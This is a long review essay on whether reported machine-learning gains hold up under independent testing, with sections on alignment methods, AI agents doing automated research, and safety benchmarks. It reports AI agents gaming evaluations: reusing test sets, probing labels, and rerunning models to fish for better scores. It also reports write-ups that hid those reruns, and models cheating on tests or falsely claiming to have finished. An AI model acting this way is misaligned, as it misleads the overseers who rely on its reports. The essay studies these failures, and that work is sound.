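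"Are GANs Created Equal?" found that most variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs) could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper. A "bad" variant with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Readers could therefore learn little about an algorithm from a paper that reported only its best score and not the number of settings tried.

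The scores measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. On photographs of faces, the variant WGAN GP scored 30.0 and the 2014 version 55.0. On handwritten digits, WGAN GP scored 20.3 and the 2014 version 6.8. A team could have reported the first result as a large gain for WGAN GP, or the second as a large gain for the 2014 version.

Still, the conclusion of Lucic and colleagues seems a little too strong for their numbers. Another variant, WGAN, averaged better than the 2014 version on all four collections. The lead was negligible on digits (6.7 against 6.8) but considerable on faces (41.3 against 55.0). The study also doesn't compare each variant's original claim with its new score, so it doesn't show how much the reported gains shrank.

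Progress was also overstated in metric learning, in which models learn to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that years of claimed advances were marginal improvements at best.

### Reported and re-measured gains in language-model reasoning

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested models that other teams had trained to solve maths problems. Many were versions of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The re-test used the same software and type of hardware for every model, with ten runs of each smaller test and three of each larger one.

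The repeats were necessary because scores varied between runs. AIME'24, a popular test taken from a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, could move a score by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computing cluster could move it by up to 8.

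The developers of the three Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% over the starting model, according to Hochlehnert and colleagues. The table compares this range, assumed to be in percentage points, with the re-measured gains, which are each new model's average score minus the starting model's.

| Benchmark | Reported gain | Open-RS1, re-measured | Open-RS2, re-measured | Open-RS3, re-measured |
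|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 10–15 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| AMC'23 | 10–15 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 10–15 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

None of the nine re-measured gains was statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no gain at all. Even the largest, 3.5 points, is 65% smaller than the low end of the reported range. Their average, 0.9 points, is more than 90% smaller.

Other gains held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, gained 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on the next year's competition, AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues call it the only model in this group with robust, significant improvements. They describe the gains of another, FastCuRL, as modest and see signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has adapted to a particular test. But the difference between the two models is fairly small. FastCuRL scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the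 six benchmarks, and its 3.3-point deficit on AIME'25 amounts to one problem.

Overfitting is easier to see in LIMR, which started from a different and larger model. It gained 10 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 51.7 to 73.5 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The gain of 21.8 points is real, but the model's developer had already published an instruction-following version that scored 74.7, slightly higher than the new method's result.

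Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models did much better. OpenThinker, trained this way, gained 18.2 points on AIME'24 and 18.7 on AIME'25 over its instruction-tuned baseline. Applying a standard discount to every reported gain would have badly underestimated OpenThinker's improvement.

### Do later authors treat old methods fairly?

The evidence for shrinkage has a weakness. Even an honest gain will shrink in later papers if researchers carelessly tune the methods they compare with their own.

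Researchers can tune methods carelessly even when they have no stake in the result. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* examined 62 benchmarks of methods for analysing individual cells. More than 60% were written by people with no connection to any method they tested, yet 66% of the benchmarks tested methods only at their default settings.

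Buchka and colleagues' design partly addresses the objection. A team promoting method C may neglect both A and B, but that gives it no reason to put A ahead of B. This reasoning fails if B needs more careful tuning than A, since default settings would then hurt B more. This could explain some of the fall from 94.7% to 64.3%, but we can't tell how much from the data.

The cross-design experiment is more open to criticism because Nießl and colleagues knew each method less well than its inventors did. They concede, for example, that PINSPlus's inventors might have normalized NEMO's data before using it. Nießl and colleagues had no method to promote, and fixing the settings in advance guarded against favouritism, but they may still have applied some methods less well than the inventors would have.

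Lucic and colleagues gave every method the same number of tuning attempts, so no method could lose just because it was tuned less. They acknowledge that equal budgets favour methods with fewer settings to tune, but consider this fair because people who use the methods face the same problem.

Hochlehnert and colleagues largely avoided the difficulty by testing the finished models that the original teams had released, so they couldn't undertrain a rival. They could still have run a model under bad conditions, so they tuned the sampling settings for each one. But this kind of re-test can't remove the effect of luck in the original training.

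The most direct answer is to let inventors run their own methods while someone else controls the test. Nießl and colleagues mention one comparison that included the inventors of every tested method as co-authors, and another in which the researchers asked the inventors to check that their methods had been implemented correctly. *Toward better benchmarking*, an article on cancer genomics, describes challenges in which teams submit their own predictions and impartial organizers score them on data the teams have never seen. Because the teams run their own methods in these challenges, they can hardly blame a poor result on someone else's tuning.

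These designs measure what a method can do when experts use it, but most users aren't experts. Nießl and colleagues suggest that performance with ordinary users may matter even more. If a gain appears only when the inventors choose the settings, later authors who fail to find it have learned something useful about the method, even if their comparison was unfair.

Comparing several neutral studies would help to show whether a method did badly because it is poor or because it was run poorly, but these studies often test different methods. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* looked at eight benchmarking studies of methods for finding differences in gene activity. Of the 37 methods tested across those studies, 22 appeared in only one.

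## Which results in alignment research shrank when others tested them?

Outside researchers rarely try to reproduce alignment results, so the field has no tallies of wins and losses like those in bioinformatics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of outside verification. None cited a replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations substantively.

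That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. With only ten papers, the 95% interval for the true share extends up to 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, since nobody can replicate it before it appears. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, though a preregistered study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles called ECAISA, one of which is independent verification. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research on each principle with a three-level rubric, and a "disclosure ladder" would determine how much a team must reveal when details are dangerous or commercially secret. The argument for a stricter code than in the rest of machine learning is that safety claims are about what will *not* happen. The 0.1% of cases that failed are then more informative than a 99.9% score, and a model might behave well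 only because it recognizes a test. Navaie has tried the rubric on eight papers and reports good agreement between ratings (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), which suggests that people can apply it consistently. It is not yet known whether papers that follow the code hold up better.

So far, the evidence that alignment research results shrink under further testing comes from individual cases, and in some of them the team that reported the gain also ran the test in which it shrank.

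### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Steering means changing these numbers while the model generates text, to push its answers towards a concept. Alignment researchers are interested in steering as an alternative to prompts, which users can get around, and to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model in ways that are hard to see.

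A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe a language model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. If a feature is labeled "baseball", turning it up should make the model write about baseball. By 2024, several teams, including one at Anthropic, had shown that they could influence what a model wrote this way.

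In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) then compared SAEs with much simpler methods. They took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to calculate the score.

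The three ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$ go into a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the score 0. A model that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

The second part of the benchmark measures how well a method detects a concept in a text. Its metric is AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

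| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Both beat SAEs at steering, and prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs. Even a simple program that counts words did far better than an SAE at detecting concepts.

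The expectation that SAEs would be a competitive way to control a model weakened. We can't calculate a shrinkage, because the earlier demonstrations had not claimed a particular lead over prompting.

*AxBench* is itself a self-built benchmark. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, did best among the methods that steer through activations, but they trained it on examples of each concept, while the SAEs had learned their features without labelled examples. Prompting beat ReFT-r1 too, as the abstract reports. Wu and colleagues' finding that their own method loses to a simple prompt is easier to believe than their finding that it beats rival methods.

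Wu and colleagues also conceded that the SAEs scored poorly partly because of poor labels. Automatic labelling tends to pick up individual words and miss broader ideas. When the team used their training examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) followed up on the labels. The researchers took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched SAE features to the tags. After discarding features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches. With these, SAE steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. It still trailed prompting, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's subtitle, "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines".

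Even the tie with LoRA isn't quite a like-for-like comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, where it was tested on 500 concepts with often obscure labels, and compared it with the score of their best-matched features, which had simpler labels. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler labels, so LoRA might have too if they had rerun it. They also tuned their selection procedure by hand to raise the benchmark's concept rating, though they kept four forums and one of the two layers they studied out of that tuning.

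The better labels and the selection of features seem more likely to explain the higher scores than the way the steering strength was chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature and describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept.

One part of *AxBench* held up well. Jørgensen and Hansen set out to defend SAEs, but when they tested 100 random features with the original labels, they got roughly the same low scores. A typical feature with an automatic label does steer badly, but this doesn't mean that no SAE feature can steer well.

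### Automated researchers and weak-to-strong training

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check all their answers. Weak-to-strong training is a small-scale model of this problem. A weak model labels the training data, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers look for ways to make the strong model better than its teacher. The usual metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

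$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 76% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.8.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on this problem. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, with two small open models as teacher and student. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

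The team then tried some of the agents' methods elsewhere. The maths and coding figures come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | Chat preferences, where the agents developed it | PGR 0.97 |
| Agents' best method | Checking maths answers | PGR 0.94 |
| Agents' best method | Checking code | PGR 0.47 |
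| "EM posterior" method | Chat preferences, where the agents developed it | PGR 0.78 |
| "EM posterior" method | Chat helpfulness, with Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 points, within the noise |

The best method lost almost nothing on maths. On code, it still had about twice the PGR of the human-tuned baseline, but its lead was only about 0.24, compared with 0.74 on chat. Another of the agents' top methods reached a PGR of 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. These drops are not shrinkage in the strict sense, because the tasks changed and the same team did the measuring. They still matter, because a method for supervising stronger models is useful only if it works on tasks its developers haven't already solved.

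The test on Sonnet 4 used Anthropic's production training system and its own measure of success, so a PGR of 0.78 and a gain of 0.5 points aren't on the same scale. In its summary, Anthropic says the team tried the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies the method as EM posterior, which was well behind the best. The failure on Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

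Part of the gap probably arose because the agents reused the test set. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score each time, so Wen and colleagues concede that the test set was "essentially" a validation set, meaning data that developers use to choose between versions. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says the team disqualified the hacks it detected. A limit on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was very strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

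How well the methods worked also depended on the models and data they were developed on. EM posterior corrects the weak teacher's labels using the strong model's initial judgments of which answer is better. On the production data, those judgments were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting them, which had the model pick A or B in a single word, was too crude, so a better version might still work.

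The comparison with people was also uneven, because the human baseline came from tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours to work. The code and data are public, so outsiders can rerun the experiments on the open models, but they can't rerun the Sonnet 4 test.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, two members of that team and a new lead author published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study with much better protection against these problems. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks.

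For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The metric was the share of the remaining room for improvement that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{untrained score}}{1 - \text{untrained score}}$$

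A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They never saw the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

Chen and colleagues then used three further tests:

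- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents didn't know about it. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model.
- **Larger models.** The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **Petri.** In this automated audit, an AI system puts the model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

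Of the three tests, Petri is the most convincing for the small models, because neither the agents nor the researchers had used it to choose the methods. They had used the held-out benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to take further. The study also found that agents who optimized only one benchmark got results that didn't generalize, so papers that develop and test an alignment method on the same single benchmark may have the same problem. However, all three tests compare the new methods with an untrained model, which is a low bar. They don't show whether a standard treatment for sycophancy, for example, would have done as well.

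The comparison with human researchers partly fills that gap. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had published on one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and the team then implemented it and trained with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

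The researchers had one attempt each, though, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. Retries matter a lot here because the metric gives a method zero if it neglects one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might well have fixed some of those ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, while the researchers had roughly four ideas per failure. If all methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best score of 150 would overstate the method's quality by about 2.6 standard errors, and the best of four by about 1.0. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

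They also warn that all their tests are only proxies for how a model will behave in real use. They didn't check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why better benchmarks alone can't remove this problem. Developers can't safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much they can infer from it about the real situation. If they judge wrongly, they may find out only after deployment.

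Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make such errors harder to spot. Agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake, so ten studies that agree could be much weaker evidence than they seem. This argument is about future systems, and the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect.

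### When the model writes up its own results

Current agents already overstate their results in ways people can catch. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which had no method of its own to promote. The test concerned machine learning in general, not alignment. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It used SDPO as the standard for comparison. In SDPO, which came from a recent paper neither model had seen, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

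On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only what the task allowed. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained at length how the new techniques worked, although the techniques had little effect. They barely acknowledged the older work that the techniques built on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had apparently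 memorized, and it didn't mention SDPO either.

This is another example of the winner's curse, but here the intention was recorded. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did the same thing. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a method that the study reported. These agents had less opportunity to embellish because they had to describe each method before they knew its score.

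People can also judge the finished research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents got six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' versions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The graders weren't neutral, because they had worked on the same questions, but rivalry probably doesn't explain scores that low.

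Agents might make independent checks easier. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing the originals. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on average, as measured by a judge model and a set of tasks that the team had built itself. To check the judge, the team collected 117 rankings from 20 researchers, who also favoured Faraday where the judge did. Replication of this kind could expose results that depended on a lucky run, but not results that depended on a poorly tuned baseline if the agent copied that baseline faithfully.

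### The alignment scores that companies publish

AI companies publish safety results for their own new models, usually in a document called a system card. Bowkis and colleagues quote two such figures, both for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures don't rank the two models, because cheating on a test and lying about the outcome are different behaviours, and a model could do either without the other.

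Both figures are unflattering, which makes them more credible than a good score would be. OpenAI also disclosed something unflattering about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, its system card says the model sometimes cheats. A few months later, Epoch observed Sol inflating its score on a task that OpenAI had not designed. The two tests are too different for their numbers to be compared, but Epoch's observation supports OpenAI's warning.

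Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and asked Sonnet to improve its behaviour on the ten failures. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% for alignment on a Petri audit. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%.

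Anthropic made both models, and its researchers helped to develop Petri. Sonnet 5 also used the Petri score to choose between its attempts, so Petri was no longer an independent test, as it had been for the small models. Anthropic's full training had to prepare the released model for much more than these ten failures. The real difference between the two models could therefore be much larger than seven points. Chen and colleagues say that the result doesn't extend to alignment overall.

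Developers often have to change the test between releases. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need to be chosen afresh for different models, because tasks that challenge one model are too easy for a more capable one. A developer may also need new scenarios once a model has learned to recognize the old ones. But if the next Claude model scored 80% on a revised audit, comparing that with the earlier 72% wouldn't show whether alignment had improved. The company would have to run the old model on the new audit and publish both scores. Even then, a higher score might partly reflect greater capability.

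Other researchers can audit the released Opus 4.8 for the same ten failures, because Petri is open source and Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks. To check the 72%, they would need to use the same scenarios, auditing model and judge, since changing any of these could move the score. They can't check the 65% without the early version of Opus 4.8. Any claim that a new training method improved a company's model has the same problem, because outsiders usually get only the finished model and can't compare it with a version trained without the method.

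## Can scores from different safety benchmarks be compared, and do they measure safety?

A company that revises its own audit can run the old model on the new version, but readers comparing two teams' results rarely have scores from the same test, because the teams have usually picked different benchmarks. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It places only 7 in its "Popular" tier, meaning that researchers treat them as a standard or cite them heavily. It classes the code repositories of 137 as stale, so anyone rerunning an older test may have to repair its software first.

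Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. This total can't be meaningfully compared with Solanke's because the two follow different inclusion rules. Yu and colleagues included benchmarks that serve to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems in general. Solanke's catalogue is about language models and also includes tests such as SimpleQA, which checks short factual answers. The lists probably overlap a good deal, so adding the totals would count many benchmarks twice.

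### One label, several quantities

Benchmarks often share the name of a metric without sharing its definition. Solanke collected examples, including these:

| Label | Benchmark | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe score | NESSiE | The model kept back information it had to withhold |
| Safety score | CASTLE | The model was safe for particular users, with all parts weighted equally |
| Medical safety score | MedSafetyBench | The model was safe on medical requests, with unequal weights |
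| Refusal rate | SafetyPrompts | The model refused harmful requests |
| Over-refusal rate | OR-Bench | The model refused harmless requests |
| "Wise refusal" rate | T3 | The model held back when it was uncertain |

A model that refuses every request would get 100% on both SafetyPrompts, where that is the best possible result, and OR-Bench, where it is the worst.

"Attack success rate" is just as ambiguous. It measures how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeed. Some benchmarks count every successful attempt, while others count an attack strategy as successful if any attempt using it succeeds. If attackers try ten strategies ten times each, and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, spread over six strategies, the attack success rate is 12% by the first method and 60% by the second.

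A single benchmark can also produce several scores from nearly the same measurement. NESSiE uses pairs of cases, one where the model should withhold a piece of information and one where it should provide it. The benchmark has separate scores for withholding and helping, and a joint score for getting both cases right. A model that scores 90% on both withholding and helping could have a joint score anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many of its failures fall on the same pairs. A model that always refuses would score 100% for withholding and 0% on the joint measure.

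Solanke didn't count how many of the catalogue's metrics clash in this way, so we don't know how common the problem is.

### The same answers under five scoring rules

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the scoring rule matters. They took five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of big AI companies, then scored each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scorer. The 13 open models in the study answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated those same answers. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average share of unsafe behaviour came out like this:

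| Scorer | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | The model gives some kind of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | The answer is specific and convincing (partial credit) | 0.45 |
| HarmEval | The answer raises an ethical concern | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | The answer gets 4 or 5 on a five-point harm scale | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | The answer contains specific harmful details | 0.12 |

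The 0.97 comes from a scorer that marks almost any answer as unsafe, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left that scorer out of their comparisons between models. The other four scores still range from 0.12 to 0.45. A team that switched from StrongREJECT's scorer to JailbreakBench's could report that unsafe behaviour had fallen by almost three quarters, even though the model had given the same answers. Three of the scorers (StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI) use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between their scores must come from their instructions and scales.

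Rankings were more stable than raw scores, at least at the extremes. One of Google's Gemma models was among the three safest under every combination of prompts and scorer, and two models modified to remove their refusal behaviour were always among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places out of 13. These benchmarks can distinguish a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but most published comparisons are between models much closer together.

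Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer shifted the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the result suggestive.

### What the scores leave out

In Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks, 79% rely mainly or only on binary outcomes, such as the share of answers that are harmful. Such a rate gives an insult the same weight as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those use a scale that the developers justified with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

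A failure rate also doesn't measure how often a failure would occur in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying it by the share of real conversations that involve the topic. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of the prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of the prompts about hate. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 hate. Multiplying these rates gives roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, so the gap between the two topics grows from about twofold to sixfold. The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which may well be wrong.

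About 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that their developers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new ways to trigger a known kind of failure, and only 7 go beyond that. Testing for known risks is sensible, but a good score is little evidence of safety from other risks, and only 34% of the benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they don't cover.

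Benchmark papers in general have similar gaps. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% presented evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they wanted to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues name "harmlessness" as a typical example from alignment benchmarks.

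Only about 8% of the papers, or roughly 36, were about alignment, so the figure for safety benchmarks could be higher or lower than 16%. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

### Why new tests keep appearing

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One said that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because AI companies then pick it up in their training data. He estimates an expiration date for each data set he publishes and updates his benchmark regularly. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had intended to, but never found out whether anybody was using the benchmark and lost the incentive. Another would have needed new data that is hard to get.

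Li and colleagues found the five interviewees through their own contacts and social media, so the group may not be typical. Still, their answers fit the number of stale repositories in Solanke's catalogue and suggest one reason why benchmarks multiply. If nobody maintains the old tests, researchers who need a working one have to build it. The interviewees from industry said they also use their own methods, evaluating products with user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour rather than published benchmarks.

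There is also a good case for new tests. Old ones saturate, meaning that the best models score too similarly for the test to separate them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. New risks also need new tests. An agent with access to a user's files can send them to a stranger because of an instruction hidden in a web page. A chatbot that only writes text can't do this, so older sets of chat prompts don't test for it.

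OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, shows that a new benchmark can measure something older ones missed. Refusal tests reward a model for refusing, so they can't detect excessive caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that over-refusal tests measure something different, since models that do well on refusal tests tend to do badly on over-refusal tests.

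The release of new safety benchmarks may be slowing. Solanke's catalogue contains 57 benchmarks from 2023, the peak year, 18% fewer from 2024 and fewer still from 2025. Solanke sees a shift from building benchmarks to consolidating them, though the catalogue may also be missing some recent work.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Two good tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, which social scientists call convergent validity. They should also agree more with each other than with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues checked both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format.

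Capability benchmarks on the same subject, such as reasoning, ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks on the same subject was often close to zero or even negative.

Desai and colleagues modelled the correlation between each pair of benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject, with about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). For example, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark agreed with each other more than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. Benchmarks that use a judge model formed a group of their own.

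Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Doctors rate newborns on the Apgar scale, which adds up five signs of health that needn't correlate. Desai and colleagues point out that safety could be a composite of this kind. If so, a single refusal test measures one component, and a paper that reports only that test shouldn't claim in its abstract that the model is safer in general.

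Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that agreement depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Different fraud benchmarks are likely to rank models in much the same order. For privacy, a model's rank depends more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm it is supposed to cover. Scorers disagree, for example, about an answer that explains how surveillance cameras can reveal private information but gives no instructions. The agreement on fraud is also less impressive because the table shows that these models were ranked almost as similarly on entirely different harms. Some of that similarity probably comes from the models without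 refusal behaviour, which are unsafe on nearly everything.

Tests of agents disagree as well. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, InjecAgent measures whether it follows instructions planted by an attacker, and R-Judge measures how well it labels records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, but second to last on InjecAgent and last at recognizing R-Judge's safe records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may do well partly because it isn't capable enough to cause harm.

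R-Judge has a more basic problem. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

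Scores from two tests can correlate when both target the same behaviour. AgentHarm and a jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between them after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The estimate rests on only 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Safetywashing

A benchmark may also measure something other than safety altogether. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety scores mostly reflect how capable a model is. A company could then train a larger model, watch its "safety" score rise and announce progress on safety, which is what they call safetywashing. They tested the idea in four steps:

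1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as maths and general knowledge, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
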